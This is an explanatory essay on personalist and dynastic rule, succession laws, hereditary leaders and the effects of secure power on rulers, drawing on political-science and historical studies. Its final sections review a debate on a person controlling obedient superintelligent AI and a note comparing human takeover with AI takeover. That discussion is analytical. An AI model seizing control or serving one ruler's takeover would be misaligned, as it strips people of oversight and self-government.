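The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that dictators start more international conflicts when no one at home can punish them for losing. She divides dictatorships by whether the leader's colleagues can restrain him and whether they are soldiers or civilians. In her study of conflicts since the Second World War, personalist rulers and military juntas started more of them than civilian party regimes, which were about as peaceful as democracies. Most of these conflicts were threats, shows of force and border clashes rather than full wars.

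Saddam Hussein fits Weeks's argument well. He became president of Iraq in July 1979, immediately had a group of senior party colleagues shot, and invaded Iran the following year. In 1990 he invaded Kuwait. Both wars went badly, but he stayed in power after each. Weeks argues that juntas are dangerous for a different reason, which is that professional soldiers are more inclined to see force as a normal way to settle a dispute.

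Kim Il-sung fits this pattern less well. He met only one of the eight tests of personalism when he invaded South Korea, and he became more powerful by using the war to remove rivals from the army and party. Soviet backing, though, may have made him bolder than his position at home alone would have. Weeks's measure of personalism also changes little while a leader is in office, so her results depend mainly on comparing different rulers and countries. Some of those countries had dangerous neighbours, which could explain both why they fought and why one man took charge.

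Christopher Way and Weeks found that personalist dictatorships were also substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that such rulers value the bomb as protection against foreign attempts to overthrow them, and have fewer generals and ministers who can object to the cost. Qaddafi, Saddam and the Kims all tried to get one. But only about twenty countries have ever made a serious attempt, so a few cases have a large effect on the estimate. Iraq had also fought Iran and regarded nuclear-armed Israel as an enemy, so a committee of Iraqi generals might have wanted a bomb too.

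A ruler who wants a bomb may also fail to build one. Most of the countries that succeeded were democracies or communist party regimes. Libya spent decades on its programme and gave it up in 2003 without coming close. In her book *Unclear Physics*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer blames the failures in Libya and Iraq largely on weak state institutions, which left both rulers unable to manage their scientists. North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006, had a strongman but also a disciplined party and a large state.

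### How personalist regimes end

Personalist dictatorships are more likely than others to end in violence and less likely to give way to democracy. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue that when these regimes collapse, the result tends to be either another dictatorship or a failed state, as reported in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*. When rebels drove Mobutu out of Congo in 1997, their leader, Laurent Kabila, became the next dictator. After Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in 1991, Somalia had no effective central government for years.

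Personal rule gives both sides reasons to fight. A general who gives up power can return to his barracks, and a defeated ruling party can contest the next election, but a personalist ruler has often killed or robbed too many people to expect a safe retirement. He has also weakened the party and army that might have negotiated a handover or kept order afterwards. After rebels killed Qaddafi in October 2011, Libya had no army able to control the country, and the militias that had beaten him soon fought one another.

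Personalism was not the only cause of this. Somalia and Congo were poor and had deep regional or clan divisions before Barre and Mobutu took over, and these conditions make it hard to build a democracy after any kind of regime. Such divisions also make it easier for one man to dominate, as Kim did with his rival factions. Foreign powers also helped arm Barre and Mobutu, then largely withdrew their support when the Cold War ended.

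Some personalist rulers leave peacefully. Mathieu Kérékou of Benin survived a coup attempt in 1975, had a popular rival in his government shot, and founded a ruling party that he led. His personalism score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 within the year. By 1989 his government had run out of money to pay its employees, and strikes spread across the country. A national conference took away most of his powers in February 1990. Kérékou lost the 1991 presidential election, accepted the result, and was elected president again five years later.

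## What changes when power passes within a family?

When a personalist dictator dies, usually nobody has an agreed right to replace him, so his supporters have less reason to stay loyal as he ages.

Naming an heir reassures these people, but it also gives them somebody else to serve. Elizabeth I of England refused to name one. In an essay for Oxford University Press, the political scientist Jørgen Møller quotes her telling the Scottish ambassador that the English always disliked whoever was governing them and looked to "the person who is next to succeed".

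Gordon Tullock argued that a ruler is safer with an heir young enough to wait. Suppose that everyone in a royal family lives to 65 unless somebody kills him first, and that the king is 50 and his son is 25. If the son waits, he takes the throne at 40 and reigns for 25 years. If he rebels now, with an even chance of reigning for 40 years or dying, he can expect an average of 20 years, so he does better to wait. If the king's 46-year-old brother were the heir instead, waiting would give him only four years on the throne, while a rebellion with the same odds would give him an average of nine and a half, so he would rebel.

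The son also gains by rebelling if his chance of success is above 62.5 percent, whereas the brother needs only 21 percent. An heir who commands troops can therefore be dangerous at any age. In Qatar in 1995, Crown Prince Hamad, who was also defence minister, took power while his father was in Switzerland.

### Eldest sons, elected kings and brothers

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on their 961 European monarchs, whose states determined succession by election, agnatic seniority or primogeniture. Under election, a small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic countries, the throne passed from brother to brother before it reached the next generation.

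| | Primogeniture | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Lost the throne to domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26 | 30 | 35 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

The second row counts monarchs who were murdered, forced to abdicate or killed in a civil war by people in their own country. An older reference work, which leaves out most of the murders and civil war deaths, gives 8, 21 and 43 percent.

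Kings under primogeniture started younger, so they would have reigned longer even if nobody had ever rebelled. The risk of deposition per year is a fairer comparison. Kings were deposed about once every 135 years of rule under primogeniture, once every 25 under election and once every 16 under seniority.

Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time, so the result depends on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Parliaments were associated with fewer depositions in comparisons between states, but made no clear difference within states. The study probably overstates the benefit of primogeniture slightly, because it counted a new succession law only if it produced a successor who survived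 his first year, which left out laws that failed immediately.

They also found that kings succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as kings succeeded by sons. This is weaker evidence for Tullock than it seems, because a brother who overthrows the king usually becomes the successor himself.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied the deaths of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, he found that 15 percent were murdered, or about one for every hundred years of rule, and that the most common motive was to put someone else on the throne. The rate fell from 1.1 murders per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. Eisner suggests that stronger laws and the doctrine of the divine right of kings explain the fall. Primogeniture spread during the same centuries, but he did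 not test whether it contributed.

Ordinary people had more reason to fear a war of succession than the murder of a king. A later study by Kokkonen and Sundell, whose abstract appears in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, covers 28 states over 800 years. They studied monarchs' natural deaths because an illness can kill a king whether or not his country is close to war. These deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less where the eldest son inherited.

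Primogeniture requires a family to disinherit everyone but the eldest son. Kokkonen and Sundell argue in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that the Catholic Church made this easier by limiting kings to one wife at a time, which left fewer sons to exclude. Ottoman sultans had no such limit, and until the early seventeenth century a new sultan often had his brothers killed. Mehmed III had nineteen of his brothers strangled in 1595.

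Children and siblings also helped protect monarchs from their own elites and from foreign powers, according to *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, a study of 27 European monarchies by Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues. This protection faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, apparently because modern armies and administrations made kings less dependent on their families.

Primogeniture's main weakness was that it put children on the throne. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir, Henry III, was nine. Henry's regent had to make concessions to the barons and fight a civil war in which a French prince tried to take the crown. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) shows that in much of Asia this weakness could bring down a dynasty. Across more than 300 dynasties in Europe and Asia, rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where sons succeeded fathers and about 6 years where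 they did not. But father-to-son succession tended to disappear within reach of the cavalry armies of Inner Asia. Mounted warriors could easily move to another leader, and they stayed with one who kept winning, so a dynasty that relied on them needed a capable adult in command.

In Europe, too, states with primogeniture lost more kings to foreign enemies than other states in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, but fewer after that. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout the period, only Mallorca fell to conquest. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest.

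### The accident of birth

When the law gives the throne to the eldest son, he inherits it even if he is unfit to rule. Charles II became king of Spain as a small child in 1665, after generations of marriages between the Spanish and Austrian branches of the Habsburg family. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. As an adult he could not govern or keep capable ministers in office, and Spain declined.

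Stories like this do not prove that kings mattered, because historians may call a king able simply because his country did well. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) avoids this problem by using the royal habit of marrying relatives. A child of related parents is more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, which on average lowers intelligence. Royal families did not know this, and many believed that such marriages preserved royal virtues. Since the crown went to the next in line whatever his abilities, inbreeding gave countries better or worse kings largely by chance.

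Ottinger and Voigtländer measured the rulers' ability using grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913. Of the 339 rulers in their data, Woods rated 123 as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He thought intermarriage among successful families produced better rulers, so his bias should have worked against Ottinger and Voigtländer's findings.

They could measure inbreeding for 238 of these rulers, as the chance that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. That chance is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of a brother and sister. Charles II's parents were uncle and niece, which would normally give 12.5%, but his figure was 25.4% because their ancestors had also married relatives.

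Among the rulers with traceable borders, a king one standard deviation more inbred scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on ability, and his territory grew by 4.7 percentage points less during his reign. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, dividing 4.7 by 0.29 shows that a king one standard deviation abler had territorial growth about 16 percentage points higher. The same method gives a 14 percent increase in the number of people living in his cities. On Woods's scale, one standard deviation is slightly less than the difference between a middling king and a capable one.

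Ottinger and Voigtländer got similar results when they used only inbreeding from earlier generations, which the king's parents had not chosen. They ran this test because a family might have married its cousins when the country was already in trouble, leaving the next king a weak state as well as bad genes. Intelligence seemed to account for about three-quarters of the effect. The kings' health and fertility, as measured by height, strength and number of children, explained little of it, although the lack of an heir could lead to war, as it did when Charles II died in 1700 and the powers of Europe fought over his throne for more than a decade.

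A larger kingdom is not necessarily better for the people who live in it. Able kings gained city population mostly by acquiring new cities, and the cities they already had grew no faster than those of less able kings. But able kings fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles, and historical accounts credit them with better finances, law and order, and living conditions.

A king's ability mattered much less where other institutions could restrain him. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the limits on royal power in the years before each reign. Where these limits were weak, a one-standard-deviation increase in the king's ability added about 14 percent to territory and 16 percent to city population. Ability had no measurable effect where a parliament or similar body imposed substantial limits. In England, a king's ability was correlated with how well the country did before 1600 but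 not afterwards.

The result about parliaments is less certain than the main one. It comes from 206 reigns, and inbreeding only weakly predicts ability among the constrained rulers. The usual statistic for the strength of that link is 5.3, and economists generally want at least 10. A simpler comparison that ignores inbreeding shows the same contrast for territory but not for city population.

Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017), in *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, found that where leaders faced weak constraints, economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others. They collected data on 2,097 leaders between 1874 and 2004, and counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. Among weakly constrained leaders, growth averaged about 2 percent a year under hereditary ones and 0.89 percent under the rest. Where constraints were strong, growth was also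 about 2 percent, and heredity made no clear difference.

They explain this with a model in which governing well takes effort, but a ruler cares even more about his child succeeding him. He makes the effort if the elite will accept the child only when he has governed well, but not if they care only whether the child is popular. Either arrangement can last, so heredity gives the elite a way to reward good government but does not make them use it. Hereditary leaders also stayed in office for 11.5 years on average, compared with 5 for others, which fits Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to stay has more reason to invest.

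Growth may also keep families in power, since Besley and Reynal-Querol find that hereditary rule is more likely to end when the economy is doing badly. They also count constraints as weak in every country below the top score on a seven-point scale, so this group includes fairly restrained governments as well as dictatorships. Their findings are compatible with Ottinger and Voigtländer's, which compare hereditary rulers only with one another. Hereditary rulers might do better than other autocrats on average even if some, like Charles II, did badly.

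### Families that can dismiss a king

A ruling family can sometimes replace a bad monarch, as Oman's did in 1970. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that this is why the Gulf monarchies survived when those of Egypt, Iraq and Libya fell. The princes who ran the Gulf's ministries had a strong interest in keeping the monarchy, while the kings who fell governed mainly through politicians and officers from outside their families.

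Kokkonen and Sundell count 33 monarchs who came to power in the absolute monarchies of Abu Dhabi, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia between the early twentieth century and 2010. Members of their own families deposed or murdered 11 of them. None of the 11 monarchs in Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which use primogeniture, lost the throne this way. The numbers are small, but they fit the European pattern. No dynasty ended when relatives removed a ruler, so the succession arrangements in the first six monarchies may have been safe for ruling families despite the danger to individual rulers.

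Abu Dhabi's ruling family learned to replace its rulers without killing them. Three rulers in a row died in family feuds between 1922 and 1928. Shakhbut ruled next, and his mother, Sheikha Salama, made her sons swear not to kill one another. By the 1960s Shakhbut was refusing to spend the country's new oil money, and in 1966 the family, with British help, replaced him with his brother Zayed. Shakhbut went into exile and later returned to live in the country.

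Senior Saudi princes and clerics deposed King Saud in 1964, after years of his extravagant spending, and made his half-brother Faisal king. For decades afterwards, the founder's sons divided the armed forces among themselves. Abdullah commanded the National Guard, Sultan ran the defence ministry, and Nayef ran the interior ministry and its police. A king who wanted to dismiss one of them had to consider the forces that brother commanded. This arrangement protected the princes from one another but did little for ordinary Saudis, who had no say in who ruled them.

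Passing the throne from brother to brother also produced very old kings. Abdullah was about 80 when he became king in 2005, and Salman was 79 when he succeeded Abdullah in January 2015. By then Sultan and Nayef had died too, and most of the next generation of princes had no comparable forces of their own.

Salman made his son Mohammed defence minister at once. In April 2015 he replaced his half-brother Muqrin as crown prince with a nephew, Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister. In June 2017 he made his son crown prince instead. The Allegiance Council, a family body that King Abdullah had set up in 2006 to help choose heirs, approved the change with 31 of 34 votes, according to state media. A month later the king moved the main domestic security forces out of the interior ministry and into a new agency that reported to him.

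That November, the authorities detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. One was Abdullah's son Miteb, whom the king had just dismissed as head of the National Guard. The government called this a campaign against corruption and said it had recovered more than $100 billion in assets. The campaign may have been partly about corruption, but it also removed the last prince with a large force of his own. In March 2020 the authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef and one of the king's brothers, Ahmed, who had reportedly opposed the new crown prince.

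The family had kept its council, but no longer had the separate armies that had made the princes' consent necessary. Mohammed bin Salman could now push through changes that clerics and cautious princes had long resisted, such as letting women drive. He could also act with little fear of his relatives. American intelligence concluded that he had approved the operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. One formal limit remains, a 2017 amendment under which the king and the crown prince may not come from the same branch of the family once the founder's sons have all reigned. If Mohammed obeyed it as king, he could not name his own son as heir.

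### Dictators who found dynasties

A dictator who is not a king has no law of inheritance to rely on, so he needs the elite to accept his son as successor. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, studied 258 such rulers since the Second World War to find out when elites accept a son. He found 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded his father. In seven of these, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of the seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen cases, the party already existed when the ruler became leader, and only three sons succeeded.

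Brownlee argues that members of an established party expect to be able to choose the next leader because the party has usually chosen one before. Where no such party exists, the ruler's associates face an open struggle for power in which most of them could lose everything. They may not admire the ruler's son, but they can all agree on him and hope to keep their jobs. There are only 22 cases, so a few decisions about whether the party or the ruler came first could change the result considerably.

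The Duvaliers of Haiti are an extreme example of family succession. François Duvalier built a militia, the Tontons Macoutes, that answered to him. In January 1971, when he was dying, he named his 19-year-old son, Jean-Claude, as his successor, and a referendum approved the choice, officially with 100 percent of the vote. Jean-Claude took over that April without a fight and ruled until 1986, when he fled to France after months of protest. Brownlee leaves Haiti out of his count because he considers it exceptional, though he notes that including it would strengthen his result.

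Syria does not fit the pattern well. The Baath Party was more than twenty years old when Hafez al-Asad seized power in 1970, and it had chosen leaders before. But Asad had since put his own supporters in charge of the party and the army. The main challenge to him came from his brother Rifaat, who commanded an elite force and tried to take over when Asad fell seriously ill in 1983. Asad later sent him abroad. On the day Asad died in June 2000, parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, the age of his son Bashar.

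In North Korea, Kim Il-sung spent two decades preparing his son Kim Jong-il, who first had to outmanoeuvre his uncle Kim Yong-ju, then a leading candidate for the succession. Kim Jong-il took over when his father died in 1994. He had much less time to prepare his own successor, and passed over two elder sons for Kim Jong-un, who was still in his twenties when he took power in December 2011. Two years later Kim Jong-un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek executed. In 2017 his half-brother Kim Jong-nam died in a nerve-agent attack at Kuala Lumpur airport, and the United States blamed North Korea.

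The Kims' relatives could not restrain the ruler as Gulf princes sometimes could, because they held office only as long as he allowed it. They were still dangerous to him, since any of them could claim the same right to rule. Inheritance may even have made North Korea's rulers more willing to kill their own relatives.

Of these three families, only the Kims still rule. In December 2024 Syrian rebels captured Damascus in less than two weeks, as much of the army refused to fight. Bashar al-Asad fled to Russia, reportedly without telling his brother Maher, who commanded one of the army's best divisions. In North Korea, Kim Jong-un has been showing his daughter, Kim Ju-ae, in public since 2022, when she was about nine. She accompanied him to Beijing in September 2025, and South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that the trip had strengthened her position as his likely successor. If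 she inherits power, she will be the first woman to lead the country.

Other dictators have installed their sons since Brownlee's study. In Turkmenistan, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow handed the presidency to his son in 2022. In Cambodia, Hun Sen passed the post of prime minister to his son Hun Manet in 2023, although the ruling party predated Hun Sen's leadership. Gabon's dynasty ended in August 2023, when soldiers overthrew Ali Bongo. He and his father had ruled for more than half a century.

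Trying to install a son can also bring a ruler down. Hosni Mubarak had been promoting his son Gamal as his successor before the 2011 uprising, and Good Authority notes that some people think this helped cause it. Egypt's generals disliked the idea of Gamal as president, and they let Mubarak fall. Nobody can know whether they would have fought for him if he had chosen one of them instead.

Syria under the Asads and North Korea under the Kims combined personalist and dynastic rule. The table compares a personalist ruler who has no agreed heir with a monarch whose relatives hold real power.

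| | Personalist rule | Dynastic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next ruler | The ruler, if he dares to name anyone | A fixed law or the senior members of the family |
| Who can remove a bad ruler | Rarely anyone in his government, except by a coup | His relatives, if they control ministries and troops |
| Most dangerous people to the ruler | Officers and aides who fear for their future | Brothers, uncles and impatient heirs |
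| How rulers get the job | By winning a struggle for power, which takes some political skill | Largely by birth, so ability varies by chance |
| Position of the ruler's relatives | They depend on his favour | They may have offices and followers of their own |
| What tends to follow the ruler's fall | Another dictator or a collapse of the state | Another member of the family, though a disputed succession can cause a civil war |
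| Economic growth | Slower than under other autocrats by some measures but not others | About 2 percent a year under weakly constrained leaders in Besley and Reynal-Querol's data |
| How the restraints fail | The ruler purges his colleagues or divides them | One branch of the family takes over the others' forces |

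## Does secure power make rulers kinder or crueller?

A king with an accepted heir and no armed rivals had less to fear than most dictators. In 2026 Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher with a background in neuroscience, and a writer on AI who uses the name cousin_it disagreed about how such safety would affect a ruler. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each revising to answer the other, and then published the results together. Both imagined one person or a small group commanding obedient AI far more capable than any human.

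Herd argues that rulers were cruel mainly because they were in danger, badly informed or competing for wealth. Monarchs could expect to die if they were overthrown, perhaps with their families, and their own officials lied to them. A ruler with obedient AI would be safe, could get the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd believes most people, including most people now in power, wish others more good than harm. He thinks such a ruler would act on that goodwill and gradually become a better person.

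In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good long-term outcome if a single ruler controls artificial superintelligence (ASI). He estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance of a terrible one, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or a psychopath. He is unsure of both figures and would prefer that nobody build ASI yet, but he thinks a single ruler would be less dangerous than millions of people with AI that could invent new weapons.

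Cousin_it argues that abuse depends mostly on how much more power the ruler has than his subjects, and cites Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese. A ruler who needed nobody could replace his subjects with creatures he liked better. Even one who meant well could force his religion or ideology on everyone. Rulers also dislike being contradicted, so they would insist on AI that agreed with them, and their sense of their own importance would grow. If several such rulers competed, those who spent the least on ordinary people would probably win.

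A reader of the debate objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler living in perfect comfort would lack that push. A three-year-old whose every wish an AI granted would probably not grow into a wise adult. Unlimited time might not help either. Suppose that each day the ruler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking the AI to help him become wiser, and a 2 in 1,000 chance of asking for a change to himself that permanently ends his interest in wisdom. His chance of becoming wiser is then only one in three, however long he lives.

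Herd replied that he does not expect anyone's values to change, and that an average person's values would be good enough. His essay makes a different argument, that secure power improves the ruler's character. His reply assumes only that the ruler has slightly more goodwill than ill will, because he would give up so little by being generous. A critic of the essay summed it up as "the real dictatorship has never been tried", and said that a person who hurts others whenever it benefits him is already evil, so removing the benefit would not make him good.

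| Premise | Whose | Can history test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers were cruel mainly because of danger, bad information and greed | Herd | Yes |
| Rulers behave better when they are safe | Herd | Partly, because some kings were fairly safe |
| Most people who reach power have more goodwill than ill will | Herd | Partly, from what rulers did when cruelty gained them nothing |
| Centuries of reflection would correct a ruler's mistakes | Herd | No, because nobody has ruled for that long |
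| Abuse grows with the gap in power | Cousin_it | Yes |
| Rulers prefer advisers who agree with them | Cousin_it | Yes for human advisers, but not for superhuman AI |
| When rulers compete, the ones who care least about people win | Cousin_it | Partly, but past rulers needed people in order to compete |

The history of rulers who needed their subjects less only partly supports cousin_it. Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea both had oil-rich rulers, but Kuwait's treated their citizens much better. Stalin is an obvious problem for Herd's explanation of cruelty, because he carried out the terror of 1937 when he had more control than ever before. Herd could reply that Stalin still felt threatened, and that no ruler has yet been safe enough to test the theory.

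### Years in office

*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) found that economies did worse the longer a leader stayed in office. The study covers 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. Each additional year in office lowered annual growth by about 0.13 percentage points, or 2.6 points by a leader's twentieth year. Inflation also rose with time in office, and political institutions got worse. These results are evidence against the idea that safety improves rulers, since a ruler who lasts has usually outlived or removed his rivals.

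At that rate, a country with one leader for 20 years would end up about 18 percent poorer than a country with four leaders who served five years each. Monarchies lost about 0.1 points for each year a leader was in office, and single-party regimes lost roughly twice as much. Time in office made no clear difference in oil-producing countries or in countries with a long history as states.

Papaioannou and van Zanden first suggested that an ageing dictator begins to plunder because he expects less time in power, like Olson's settled bandit turning back into a roving one, or that frightened officials stop telling him the truth. In the published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), they blame bad information and a change in the ruler's personality, the "winner effect". Honest AI could solve the information problem for Herd's ruler, and a ruler who expected to live for centuries would not have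 the ageing dictator's reason to plunder. But if winning itself makes people worse, a ruler who could never lose might become the worst of all. The study did not measure what the rulers knew or how their personalities changed, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Timing may also explain part of the pattern. New leaders often take over after a war or an economic crash, when growth is about to recover anyway, and this makes their early years look good. Economists have also found that autocracies' economies grow faster as the regime ages, for about its first 30 years, so a regime's age may help growth even if a ruler's long stay in power hurts it.

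Slow growth is also different from cruelty. Robert Mugabe took power in Zimbabwe in 1980, and his worst killing came between 1983 and 1987, while he still had a major rival. His army massacred perhaps 20,000 people in the region where that rival had his support. The economy collapsed in Mugabe's third decade in power, when he was more secure.

### Two safe monarchs

In October 1685, Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, ending the toleration his grandfather had granted French Protestants, the Huguenots, in 1598. He was very secure at the time, with an adult son and two grandsons to succeed him, no serious rival in France, and a recent truce that let him keep his latest conquests. The Huguenots made up about a twentieth of the population. They had lost their fortresses in the 1620s and had mostly stayed loyal when nobles rebelled during Louis's childhood.

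The army had already been lodging soldiers in Protestant homes, where they abused families into converting. Louis now banned Protestant worship, ordered the remaining Protestant churches destroyed, and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country. Courts sent men caught fleeing to row in the galleys. Even so, roughly 150,000 to 200,000 people escaped.

Bad information played some part. Officials had sent Louis long lists of converts, and he justified the revocation by claiming that most Huguenots had already become Catholics. But accurate information was available. In 1689 his military engineer, Vauban, wrote a memorandum for the war minister that called the conversions false and warned that thousands of sailors and soldiers had joined France's enemies. Louis kept the policy until he died in 1715.

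Louis probably also believed that he was saving the Huguenots from hell. If so, he harmed them partly out of goodwill, and weighing a ruler's kindness against his malice would not have predicted what he did. But he also wanted to outshine a rival, the Habsburg emperor, whose side had just won glory across Catholic Europe by saving Vienna from the Ottomans. Herd could reasonably say that the ruler he describes would lack this motive.

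Peter Leopold, who became grand duke of Tuscany in 1765 at 18, used his security differently. He belonged to the powerful Habsburg family and had no rival for his throne. In 1786 he abolished torture and the death penalty in a criminal code that drew on the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria's ideas. He also worked on a constitution that would have limited his own power, though he never put it into effect.

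He was still illiberal in some ways, such as keeping a large network of spies. In 1790, after he had left for Vienna to succeed his brother, Tuscans rioted against his reforms, and he restored the death penalty for inciting revolt. Like Mugabe, he was harsher when people opposed him, as Herd would predict.

The Roman emperor Augustus is a clearer example of a man who became milder. In 43 BC, while he was still fighting for power, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The historian Appian counted about 300 senators and 2,000 men of the next rank on them. Augustus defeated his last great rival in 30 BC, ruled for more than 40 years, and executed comparatively few people. The philosopher Seneca refused to call this mercy, because he thought Augustus had only grown tired of cruelty.

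Seneca wrote this for the emperor Nero, his pupil, who took the throne at 16. By most accounts Nero governed well for about five years while he relied on Seneca and the commander of the guard. He then had his mother killed, and later forced Seneca to commit suicide. The ancient writers who tell this story disliked Nero, but few historians doubt that he became more violent as he escaped the people who had guided him.

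Individual cases support either answer, so a fair test would need many rulers whose safety changed for reasons unrelated to their character. Kokkonen and Sundell's data on European succession laws come close to providing one, because kings were much less likely to lose their thrones after their states adopted primogeniture. Nobody seems to have checked whether those kings also began to treat their subjects better. For now, the history of secure monarchs mainly suggests that safety leaves a ruler freer to act on his beliefs, whatever they are.

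### Experiments on power

The best-known study of power is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. It is poor evidence because the researcher Thibault Le Texier later found in its archives that the organizers had coached the guards to be harsh.

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 students to manage fictitious workers. Half could change the workers' pay, transfer them or fire them, while the other half could only persuade them. The managers with more power gave more orders, thought less of the workers' performance and were less interested in meeting them socially. The study is a classic, but it had only 14 people in each group, too few to measure the size of the effect precisely.

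Some later findings of this kind have failed to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had first recalled having power over someone, 33 percent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12 percent of those who had recalled being under someone's power. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view.

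In a related experiment, people who had recalled a time when they had power were more likely to assume that a colleague would understand a sarcastic message. The difference was large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When the Many Labs 3 project repeated the experiment with roughly 3,000 people, mostly students at about 20 universities, the difference was close to zero. Remembering a moment of power is a weak substitute for having it, so the failed replication is better evidence about this method than about how power affects kings.

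In a 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders decided how to divide payments between themselves and their followers, who could not remove or punish them. Leaders could earn more by choosing an option that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders who had more followers or more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In the second, with 240 participants, people who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

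These leaders were completely secure and still behaved worse when they had more power, which is evidence against Herd. But they could gain a few francs by cheating others. A ruler who already owned everything would not need to do that, so the experiment cannot show how he would behave.

Other experiments fit Herd's view better. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead found in 2010 that leaders who enjoyed dominating others withheld useful information and sidelined skilled group members when their own position was at risk, but not when it was secure. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found that powerful people who felt incompetent were more aggressive, and that reassuring them removed the effect. Both sets of experiments used small samples, and no one has repeated either set on the scale of Many Labs 3.

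Surveys by Aleksandra Cislak and colleagues may reconcile these results. In samples of several hundred people each, those who felt they had more power over others were more aggressive and exploitative, while those who felt more in control of their own lives were less so. Herd's ruler would have more of both than anyone in history, and we cannot tell from the surveys which would matter more. The surveys also compared different people with one another, and aggressive people may simply be more likely to seek power. No experiment can give someone absolute power for life, so this kind of research cannot test the case Herd cares about.

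### Who gets to the top

People who are already corrupt may be better at gaining power, even if power itself does not corrupt. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that narcissists, psychopaths, sadists and habitual manipulators often rise to power, partly because many of them crave it. Where politics involves murder and betrayal, people who hesitate to do either are at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann think such traits are fairly stable through life and partly genetic, so a malevolent ruler would probably keep them even if his position were secure.

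Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolent rulers are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They quote Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, as saying that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the slow hangings of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. Historians have reason to distrust Speer, and some doubt this story. If the story is true, Hitler enjoyed cruelty that did nothing to protect him. Althaus and Baumann admit that people may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in others. They also accept that power itself may have made some rulers worse.

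Evidence from living politicians has similar problems. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared 157 politicians who had run in recent elections, using personality ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. The 14 it classed as having autocratic tendencies scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness than the others, even when compared only with others on the right. But only about six scholars rated each politician, and they already knew how the politician had behaved in public. Several of the 14, including Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, led countries where voters could remove them. Vladimir Putin had been in power for years when he was rated, so his ratings cannot show whether he was callous before he took power.

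Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful, and guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are sadistic towards most others. His estimate of a 1 to 10 percent chance of a terrible ruler therefore depends on how much likelier such people are to seize supreme power, which nobody has measured. If exactly 1 percent of people are sadistic in this way, and they are ten times as likely as everyone else to seize supreme power, they will make up about 9 percent of those who do. If they are fifty times as likely, they will make up about a third.

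Tom Davidson raises the same problem in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note that compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He argues that someone willing to do this is likely to be worse than the average person, and he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, partly because humans are more likely to be sadistic or vengeful. But he also argues that callous people often do harm for practical reasons, and that a person who already ruled the world and had everything he wanted would have fewer such reasons, which supports Herd's view.

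A ruler with fewer practical reasons to harm people could also have fewer reasons to spare them. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that conquerors had treated some people well because they needed those people. The commenter thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. Another commenter replied that once people are fed and safe, most of what they want comes from other people. That may give a ruler a reason to keep his subjects alive, but some rulers want their subjects to be afraid.

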